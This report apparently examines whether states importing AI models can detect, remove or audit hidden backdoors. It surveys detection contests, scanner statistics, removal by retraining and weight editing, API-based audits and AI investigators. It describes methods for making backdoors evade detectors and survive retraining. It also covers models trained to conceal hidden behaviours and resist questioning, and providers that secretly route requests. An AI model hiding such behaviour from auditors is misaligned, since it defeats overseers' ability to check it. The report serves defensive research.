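The weakness behind such an alarm may be a good reason for an importing state not to use the model, whoever is responsible for the weakness, but it is a poor reason to accuse the exporter of sabotage.

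### When the attacker tries to hide

Most TrojAI rounds used backdoors that were not designed to escape detection. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, tested what happens when they are. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

The contest used small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, traffic signs and other standard pictures. In three of its five tracks, contestants had to tell backdoored models from clean ones, name the label that a backdoor forced, or mark the position and shape of the trigger. In a fourth track, they built backdoored models that existing detectors would miss. The organisers then used one of the best evasion methods to make 1,000 new models, half backdoored and half clean, and asked contestants to tell them apart in a final round.

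| Task | Measure | Best existing detector | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored models from clean ones | ROC-AUC | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Name the forced label | Accuracy | 56% | 99% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true area | 7% | 28% |
| Final round, with models made to evade detection | ROC-AUC | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the evasion track, existing detectors had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, but the winning entries reduced this to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In the final round, two of the three existing detectors still did no better than guessing, but the defenders' new detectors separated the models perfectly.

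Mazeika and colleagues conclude that future detectors may catch a backdoor that current ones miss. This gives some reassurance to a state that has downloaded an open-weight model, because the file does not change and the state can scan it again whenever a better detector appears. However, the backdoor may already have caused damage by then.

The contest also gave the defenders advantages that an importer would lack. The winners of the first track and of the final round used classifiers that took the network's weights as input. In the first track, the organisers supplied about a thousand labelled networks for training, from the same source as the hidden ones. A foreign intelligence service will not give an importer a thousand of its backdoored models. The defenders also moved last, whereas in a real import the developer can test its model against every public detector just before release.

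The language-model edition that followed in 2023 involved 1,000 triggers planted in a single model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later contest by the European Space Agency. The contestants knew that the model had backdoors and what the exact text of the payloads was, so they only had to reconstruct the triggers.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team's inputs produced the right payload 98.7% of the time, but the team scored only 0.167 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random sentences of the same general kind scored about 0.14, because they shared a few words with the real triggers by chance. The contestants had found other inputs with the same effect, much as the gradient searches in ToxScreen found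 jailbreaks, so their results revealed almost nothing about what the attacker had planted.

### How hard the attacker trained the model

An attacker may be able to evade detection by changing only the ordinary settings for planting a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the share of poisoned examples, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the length of training. They used small models that judge whether a film review is positive or a message is hateful.

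Test makers usually choose moderate settings because these produce an effective backdoor quickly. Yan and colleagues compared them with two alternatives:

- In light training, they poisoned 0.5% of the examples instead of 3%, made smaller adjustments to the weights, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked on 70% of triggered inputs.
- In heavy training, they kept the poisoned share at 3% but made the adjustments five times as large and continued for 200 passes through the data.

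Researchers tested three detectors on two tasks with three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 combinations, both light and heavy training made the backdoor harder to detect. In one case, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Light and heavy training make a backdoor harder to detect for different reasons. After light training, the trigger has only a modest effect on the model's confidence, so a search may find the right words but reject them because their effect looks too weak. Heavy training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar words, so a gradient search has no signal that it is close. It also moves the weights far from those of an ordinary backdoored model, which makes classifiers trained on such models less reliable.

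Yan and colleagues did not test large language models, so their figures may not apply to them, but their argument about motives probably does. A researcher who has to make hundreds of backdoored models wants each one to train quickly, while an attacker needs to train only one and cares more about keeping the backdoor hidden. If so, the heavily poisoned models in Microsoft's and ToxScreen's tests were easier to detect than a real attacker's would be.

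### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose officials put the chance of a backdoor at 5% before they test a model. Call this prior estimate p, the scanner's detection rate d and its false positive rate f. If the scan finds nothing, the chance becomes

P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms. With d = 0.88 and f = 0, the formula gives

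0.05 × 0.12 / (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

A minister would probably accept that. But if the exporter is a capable state that has prepared its model against published scanners, the detection rate might be only 10%. That figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. The same clean scan would then lower the chance of a hidden trigger from 5% to about 4.5%, which is hardly worth the cost of the test.

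The false positive rate is also uncertain. Microsoft's team tested only 13 clean models for fixed outputs and got no false alarms. A scanner with a 21% false positive rate would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.79¹³), so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with any rate up to about 21%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

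The next table gives the chance of a backdoor after each possible result, again starting from 5%.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Chance after a clean scan | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 88% | 5% | 0.7% | 48% |
| 88% | 21% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 21% | 5.7% | 2% |

When a scanner's detection rate is high, its false positive rate hardly affects how far a clean scan can be trusted, but it determines how far an alarm can be. With a false positive rate of 21%, more than four in five alarms from the better scanner would be false.

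In the bottom row, a clean scan slightly raises the chance of a backdoor, because backdoored models pass more often than clean ones. This can happen in practice. In the 2022 challenge, some contestants made backdoored models that certain detectors rated cleaner than models without backdoors. The scoring rules had mistakenly rewarded this, but an attacker who overdid the disguise would get the same result. A defender who noticed could reverse the test and treat unusually clean results as suspicious.

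Testing more models of the same kind would make some of these figures more precise. With 36 detections out of 41, the true detection rate for that kind of backdoor could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Even at 74%, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 1.4%. Whether the chance is 1.4% or 4.5% depends on who planted the backdoor, and testing more similar models can't settle that.

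### Why no public test set supplies the missing figure

A state needs to know what share of the backdoors planted by a capable foreign service its scanner would catch. To measure that share directly, a tester would need a sample of models known to contain backdoors planted by such services, and no such sample is public.

Testers therefore make their own models, and they tend to use simple triggers and payloads because software must be able to insert the triggers into thousands of prompts and recognise the payloads. All of TrojAI's text triggers were words or short phrases, and the programme left out triggers that affect a whole text, such as its style. ToxScreen's triggers are more varied, but a tester can still name its payloads in advance. A flaw in the login check for one agency would be much harder to score, because the tester would have to inspect every program the model wrote.

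Testers also need many models, so they use small ones and keep the training short. They usually add a backdoor to an existing model through brief fine-tuning. The original developer could add one much earlier and let months of further training cover the traces. The systems a ministry is most likely to want are frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents, which Reese and colleagues list among the areas that TrojAI covered only in part or not at all.

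Secrecy solves only part of the problem. NIST could hide its test models from the teams that built detectors so they couldn't tune their software to the answers, but an adaptive attacker needs only a published detector. A government could make the test more demanding by also keeping its detector secret and hiring experts to build difficult backdoors. The test would still measure the detection rate against those experts, and officials would have to judge how closely a foreign service resembles them.

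### Less capable attackers

Public tests can still be useful to an importer, because hidden triggers need not come from a capable state. A hobbyist may publish a backdoored version of a popular model, or a criminal may copy a recipe from a research paper. A company may also unknowingly fine-tune a model on data that someone else has poisoned. Attackers who follow published recipes will often use the same fixed phrases and moderate settings as the test makers, so a detection rate of 88% may be about right for their triggers.

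Test results are a less reliable guide to accidental poisoning. Poisoned text mixed in with many ordinary web pages may affect a model only lightly, and the detectors in Yan and colleagues' study did worse under some conditions, including light training. But nobody has designed such a backdoor to evade a particular scanner, so the tests are closer to this case than to a deliberate operation by a foreign service.

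An importer can account for both kinds of attacker by splitting its initial estimate between them. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of a simple backdoor, which the scanner catches 88% of the time, and a 1% chance of one planted by a capable state, which it catches 10% of the time. If there are no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance of a simple backdoor from 4% to 0.5%, but the chance of a state backdoor only from 1% to 0.9%. The total falls from 5% to 1.4%, which is a real gain for what may be a few hours of computing. About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from a state backdoor.

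## Can a state remove a trigger it has not found?

A state can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Researchers have done this with language models, mostly by training the models further. But ordinary training often leaves a backdoor working, and an attacker can design one to survive it. A state that doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check whether the removal worked.

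### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only in response to the examples it uses. Suppose the ministry retrains its coding model on thousands of well-written programs. If none of the prompts names the tax authority, the model never leaves the gap in the login check during training, so training never penalizes the gap and does not directly weaken the backdoor.

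The backdoor may fade anyway, because each weight serves many purposes and a change made for one of them can disturb the others. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one small step of clean training:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η · (G_bd · G_cl)

L measures how far the model is from producing the payload when the trigger is present, so a low L means a strong backdoor. The gradient G_bd is the direction of weight change that raises L fastest. G_cl is the corresponding direction for errors on clean examples, and η is the step size. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so L rises and the backdoor weakens. Clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor if they point the same way.

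Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on its initial strength and how much it conflicts with the new training. In the three models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored in the usual way, the gradients conflicted, so clean training should at first have weakened the backdoors. But the formula covers only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

### How much survives

In one set of experiments, almost nothing faded. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their payload sent the user's private data to an outside server. They took backdoored models and trained them further on clean examples, then tested them on two benchmarks:

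- On τ-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples.
- On WebArena, where agents use websites, it stayed at 100%. The clean examples came from the same dataset that had installed the backdoor, with the poisoned examples taken out.

The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer would have thought the training was going well. But the backdoors were unusually strong, since poisoned examples had made up half of the original training data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. Also, only 70 of the clean τ-Bench examples involved airline bookings, the subject of the test.

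Zhan and colleagues found that clean training weakened backdoors much more in coding agents. Their trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They trained three Qwen models on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming problems, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Before the clean training, all the backdoors had worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

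| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor prepared to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Longer training on closely related tasks may partly explain why these backdoors faded and those of Boisvert and colleagues did not, although the WebArena backdoor survived training on closely related data too. The share of poisoned examples doesn't explain the difference, because half of the examples that Zhan and colleagues used to install their backdoors also contained the trigger.

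Reinforcement learning removed almost none of the backdoor behavior in two studies. Boisvert and colleagues ran three rounds on a τ-Bench agent, which raised its success on ordinary tasks from 35% to 45% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. None of the training tasks contained the trigger. Even if some had, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have earned the full reward. Zhan and colleagues report that backdoors also survived reinforcement learning aimed at safety in Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment.

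The two right-hand columns of the table matter most to a state worried about a capable exporter. They cover cases where the attacker trained the model a little more before release, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with clean training. This worked even though the attacker had none of the data the developer would later use. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one they designed to last kept more than 99%.

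However, when Zhan and colleagues installed the backdoor in the largest model in the table, its score on a standard set of programming problems fell from 34% to 7%, so no ministry would have chosen it. A real attacker would have to make the backdoor durable without reducing the model's performance that much.

### Installing a backdoor to get rid of one

Since clean examples don't activate the hidden trigger, a defender might do better with a trigger of its own. In defensive poisoning, the defender adds a second backdoor, B, to a model that already contains an unknown one, A. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to B's trigger, a step called unlearning, and hopes this also removes A.

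Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which they set up as an office, banking or personal assistant. The triggers were the user's location (such as Reykjavik), a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style of writing. The actions they set off included transferring money, changing a password and deleting a folder of security keys. Nearly every combination of trigger and action worked on about 100% of triggered inputs when first installed.

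Across 115 experiments, installing a new backdoor erased the existing one about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the existing backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's payload instead, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. If rerouting happened in an importing state's model, the foreign trigger would still work, but it would set off behavior the state had chosen.

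Unlearning B then removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues measured this second step in 40 runs, and A's attack success rate ended below 5% in 35 of them. This step worked better when they trained the model to continue the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to announce that it had seen B's trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18).

A never fully survived the first step when B had the same type of trigger, for example when both responded to a location. This pattern looked especially useful because a defender could install one backdoor of each plausible type, but it may come from the design of the experiment. Huang and colleagues had trained the model to write a fixed phrase before it acted, such as "Magic location detected!", and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. Installing B therefore changed what the model did after a phrase that A also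 relied on. A foreign attacker would have no reason to use the same phrase as the defender.

Attackers can also install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four into the same model, defensive poisoning erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning the defender's backdoor still helped, bringing 19 of 21 backdoors below 5%.

Cleaning stopped the harmful behaviour in one model but left traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined the model with a tool that estimates which words each layer is steering the output towards. Before cleaning, the model transferred money when the user's internet address fell within a certain range. Afterwards, it answered normally, but words linked to the old trigger still ranked among the tool's top ten for some middle layers. Later training might revive such a backdoor more easily than it could build one from nothing.

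### Merging the unknown backdoor with known ones

A related method tries to make the hidden trigger produce the same harmless answer as the defender's triggers. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, start by installing two backdoors, with triggers such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both produce a neutral sentence, "What can I say". The training minimises

L_total = L_inj + α · L_cluster

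L_inj measures the model's errors on the clean examples and on the two new backdoors. L_cluster measures the distance between the internal states that the two triggers produce in the model's last layer, and α keeps the two terms at a similar size. As training brings the states for the two known triggers closer together, the state for the unknown trigger tends to move toward them, and the model starts to produce the neutral sentence for that trigger too. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the known triggers appear, which should also correct its response to the unknown trigger.

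Lin and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion weights, whose triggers were a word, a phrase or a whole paragraph. The average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6%. Plain fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% in one model and about 90% in the other two. The method also worked in a small test where the model began with a refusal and only then produced the harmful answer.

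These results are better than those of Huang and colleagues, but the main test was easier. The models only had to judge whether film reviews were positive, and Lin and colleagues assume that the defender has clean examples from the training data. An importing state usually doesn't know which task an attacker has targeted. A gap in a login check also depends on the program around it, so a hidden trigger for such a gap may not merge as easily with triggers that produce one fixed sentence.

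### Cutting the backdoor out of the weights

A defender who does find a trigger can edit the weights directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compare the model's internal state on prompts with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction b, which they scale to length 1. If W is a table of weights that writes to the internal state, then

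W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

is the same table with everything it wrote along b removed. This is called weight orthogonalisation, because what W′ writes is always at right angles (orthogonal) to b.

The simple version has a side effect. The direction b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it made one model answer 14 percentage points more of them. Kim and colleagues adjust the edit to protect refusals, which cut the increase to 6 points. They tested their method and four others on six backdoors in each of two small models:

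| Method | Needs the trigger? | Average attack success left, Gemma 3 4B | Average attack success left, Qwen3 4B | Ability lost (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% | None |
| CROW, which also penalises abrupt changes between layers | No | 5% | 63% | 15%, 4% |
| BD-VAX, which uses practice backdoors to find and suppress suspicious components | No | 38% | 28% | None |
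| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to clean examples | Yes | 29% | 30% | None |
| Weight orthogonalisation | Yes | 2% | 5% | Under 1% |

The same method often removed one backdoor completely and left another almost untouched, which the averages don't show. No method that could be used without knowing the trigger was reliable on both models.

The fourth row shows that a ministry may fail to remove a backdoor even if it guesses the trigger correctly. Two of the six backdoors made the model insert a secret key into code. They still worked at least 84% of the time after the model was trained on correct answers to ordinary instructions with the known trigger added. The training probably failed because most of those instructions were not about code. The ministry could write training examples that name each of its agencies, but the examples would have to ask for login code and include carefully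 checked answers. They would then train the model directly against this particular backdoor, even if nobody knew which agency was the trigger.

Pruning is a cruder way to edit a model, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The defender deletes part of the network, hoping that the backdoor sits in a small, fragile part of it and that ordinary abilities are spread widely. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their ToxScreen models and measured the remaining abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

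Removing parts of the model partly worked against backdoors that stop refusals. Removing half of the attention heads, which connect each token to earlier ones, cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the other main type of layer cut it to 7%. Either way, the models lost about a quarter of their MMLU score, which is too much for most uses.

Backdoors that make answers negative weakened no faster than general ability. At 50% pruning, their attack success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, and the MMLU score fell from 58% to 44%. At 90% pruning, the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, but the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. Nobody would use a model in that state, so the rise mainly shows that heavy pruning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor before it destroys the model's general ability.

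### Removal with a proof

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Two of the cryptographers who proved that some backdoors are undetectable helped show this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting a faulty program without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of those two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. Even if each of the three steps fails 15% of the time, the answer is right more often than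 not. The user repeats this with many values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct.

The same approach works on a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. For example, suppose a model predicts a number from several measurements, and the true answer is close to a weighted sum of them. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender draws a random line through x*, queries the model at two other points on the line, and extends the straight line through those two answers back to x*. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. Randomly chosen points almost always avoid a backdoor, because one that affected more than a small share of inputs would make the model fail an ordinary accuracy test. Testing only slight variations of x* would be much less safe, because an attacker can corrupt everything near a chosen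 input.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds of rule:

- For weighted sums, small errors in the model's ordinary answers can grow in proportion to n. In a special case with harmless random noise, they grow more slowly.
- For polynomials, which also multiply measurements together, the defender needs d + 1 points on each line, where d is the largest number of measurements multiplied in one term. Errors can grow by a factor of the order of (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 measurements and d = 3, that is about 700 million, so the model would have to be extraordinarily accurate to begin with.
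- For some yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees, the defender can build a whole clean model. The method uses the suspect model to find which simple patterns in the inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each from fresh, trustworthy examples. The result is almost independent of anything the attacker chose.

The guarantees require no access to the weights and no trust in the supplier. They hold only if the defender knows that the true answers follow one of these rules and if inputs are spread evenly over the range of possibilities. A tax office might conceivably have a scoring model that comes close to meeting these conditions, but nobody knows a comparable rule for writing software. The right login check for one prompt can't be calculated from a model's answers to a few random prompts, and a single prompt has many acceptable answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe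 their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems in future.

### How would anyone know it had worked?

In all the experiments on language models, the researchers tested whether removal had worked by using the trigger, which they knew because they had planted it. An importing state can retrain a model, but it can't run this test because it doesn't know the trigger. Normal behaviour after retraining proves little, since the model also behaved normally before.

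The state could plant its own test backdoors, run the removal method, and check whether they still work. If they do, the method has failed. Successful removal would be weaker evidence that a foreign backdoor is gone too. When Huang and colleagues installed several backdoors together and then unlearned one whose trigger they knew, the success rate of 52 of the 60 others fell below 5%, but 8 stayed above it. Those backdoors had also all entered the model in the same way, whereas the foreign one may have entered differently from the state's.

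A low attack success rate can also be enough for an attacker. After both stages of clean training, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model still worked on 2 of 100 inputs in a harder test that placed the trigger early in the agent's work. That backdoor counts as cleared by the 5% standard that Huang and colleagues use. But if each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who could show the agent the trigger 100 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

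The state can still estimate how much removal helps. Suppose it puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and removal works 87.5% of the time, as it did in the 40 runs. The chance that a working backdoor remains is then about 0.6%. With only 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 96%, which would put the remaining chance between 0.2% and 1.4%. If the exporter prepared the backdoor to withstand retraining, removal might hardly lower the chance, just as with a clean scan.

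A state can combine scanning and removal, but it should scan first and keep an untouched copy of the original file. Retraining may erase traces that a better scanner could find later, so without the copy the state might never learn that someone had attacked it.

### What retraining costs

The computing needed to retrain a medium-sized model is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so retraining a model with 32 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 13 hours, which costs roughly $40 at $3 an hour. Real projects use several chips and many trial runs, so the total might reach hundreds or thousands of dollars. The largest open-weight models cost far more to retrain, partly because they need many chips to hold the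 weights.

Staff time is probably the greater expense. Staff have to prepare the clean examples, check the code in them, and repeat every quality and safety test on the changed model. They have to do all of this again for each new release.

The loss of ability is harder to predict. Lin and colleagues report losses of at most 0.5%, while Huang and colleagues found that the better version of their second step reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. Safety can change too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning made Gemma refuse more harmful requests after some attacks and fewer after others.

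All these figures come from models with at most 8 billion weights, mostly on narrow tests. Much of a leading coding model's skill comes from long and expensive training that a ministry can't repeat, and further training on a few thousand examples of ordinary quality could easily make the model worse. Zhan and colleagues may have seen this in their 30-billion-weight model. Its scores on the training tasks improved, but the share of new problems it solved fell from 6.7% to 4.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. A ministry that bought the foreign model because it was slightly better than its rivals could lose that advantage by cleaning it.

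## What can be checked when the model is reached only through an API?

Through an API, a state can catch some crude backdoors and can often notice when a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. It may also be able to get technical proof that a particular model produced an answer. It can't rule out a hidden trigger, because no feasible number of queries would reveal one that works like a digital signature.

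### What the importer loses without the weights

Most of the methods described so far need the model's files. Without them, examiners can't calculate gradients to search for a trigger, record internal activity for a probe, or retrain the model to weaken a backdoor. They also can't keep a copy to scan again later. The provider can change an API model overnight, and the old version may be gone by the time anyone suspects it had a hidden trigger.

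Some APIs return the probabilities of likely tokens as well as the text. BAIT, the scanner that searches for payloads, can work from these probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. Providers can also withdraw such features, and several restricted a related one after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full list of probabilities.

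### Changes outside the weights

An API answer comes from a service that includes more than the model. The provider can put hidden instructions (a system prompt) in front of the user's text, send some requests to another model, or filter and rewrite the answers. Even honest providers do some of this. When TokenRhythm Technologies tested commercial services for *API-TAIL* (2026), it had to analyse ten of them separately because they used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompts, or ignored a setting users had chosen.

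The provider also knows which account a request comes from, and usually which country. In the example of the ministry's coding model, the provider could send every request from the tax authority's account to a second model that leaves the gap in the login check. The trigger would then be the customer's identity, which appears in neither the prompt nor the weights. The tax authority would receive faulty code even if an inspector had certified the main model's weights as clean.

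A ministry can check whether the provider treats its requests differently by sending the same tasks from its own account and from an account with no visible connection to it, then comparing the answers. This test may miss a difference if the provider singles out only some of the ministry's requests or recognises the test.

### Letting the model talk to itself

One way to search for a backdoor through an API is to feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried this on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They had trained the models to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. They started from 20 ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", and ran each loop for up to ten steps.

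The payload appeared in 23 of the 120 loops (19%), in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times revealed it for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The loop works because it feeds the model's answer back as a user message, which leads the model to write more text like the user messages in its training data. That text can include a trigger, which sets off the backdoor at the next step.

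Hasan and Hossain report that 92% of the alarms were correct when each loop is counted separately. The result is weaker when counted by model, since the method flagged five of the six backdoored models but also one of the six clean ones. That clean model, Llama, produced two false alarms, one of them for mentioning surveillance cameras, while its backdoored version produced only one alarm. Stopping after four steps would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but that limit was derived from the same data and needs to be tested on new data.

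The larger problem is that these models, like those used to test Microsoft's scanner, were unusually likely to write out their triggers, because 80% of the training examples contained a backdoor. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of examples, and they have not tested the method at those levels. The tester must also recognise the payload, which was easy here because it was a fixed label.

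### Sending another AI to investigate

A second AI model can question the suspect model, follow up on odd answers, and propose what it might be hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours depend on a condition. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

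The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three additional tools worked best:

- Making the suspect continue raw text, without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Making it write the user's next message raised the rate to 53.2%.
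- Choosing the first words of its answer raised the rate to 51.6%.

In each case, another model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools worked no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than these three, so being limited to black-box access was not the main obstacle in this test.

The second tool exposed the bias towards Anthropic in 29 of 32 investigations of two of the models that had it, although nobody had described the condition that triggered the bias. The suspect model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tried different employers.

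The scores are limited evidence about imported models. An API provider can refuse all three tools, since it controls how its service formats a conversation. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure a false positive rate. Success also fell to an average of 22% on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then been penalised for confessing. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but a provider could also train its model more thoroughly to resist questioning.

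Some failures may also reflect weak backdoors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller versions of these models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed the intended behaviour both in more than half of the situations meant to produce it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did.

Narrower conditions are much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques on the models they had trained to encourage violence on behalf of one politician. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of user activated the behaviour. When they had the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Petri, an automated auditing program, could not reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones unless it was given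 the name. When it was given both the name and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the smallest untrained model gave similar answers in 70%.

A yes-or-no verdict from an AI investigator is weak evidence. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studied a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor that read 36 outputs from a model almost always reported a hidden policy, whether or not there was one. But it named the right trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none of 10 on a clean one. Its sample included outputs produced under the trigger, so it only had to notice the pattern. An importer would have to guess which conditions to vary.

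### Is it the advertised model?

A company that rents out a well-known open-weight model might save money by serving a smaller or compressed version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor runs the published weights to get reference answers, sends the same prompts to the API, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test calculates

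MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two API answers, k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches an API answer at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the same model wrote all the answers, the result should be close to zero. To test whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the result is at least 6.

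With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights published by Meta.

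The test could also detect a model that someone had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A clumsily installed backdoor might therefore show up in ordinary answers. But an attacker can train the model to avoid this. Lamerton and Roger penalised their models for departing from the original model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, and the remaining difference was tiny.

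Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A provider could also recognise a well-known benchmark and send those prompts to the genuine model. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because differences in hardware and software change the results slightly. Even with random choice turned off, none of 100 answers from various API services exactly matched those from the same model on the auditors' own machine.

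API-TAIL was designed for providers that substitute only some answers. It measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, sₜ measures how improbable that token was, Hₜ is the average of sₜ under the claimed model, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer from the claimed model should have a z near zero. The method first adjusts for settings that make the whole batch more or less predictable, then counts the answers with a z above 3.

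When another model supplied 10% of the answers, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution with 200 requests in 13 of 16 tests. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests cost less than 16 US cents. Adapted versions of two older methods, including Gao and colleagues', had no power to detect substitution in the same conditions. But API-TAIL completely missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same Qwen model, even with 400 requests. When only 5% of answers were substituted, its chance of detection ranged from zero to 96%.

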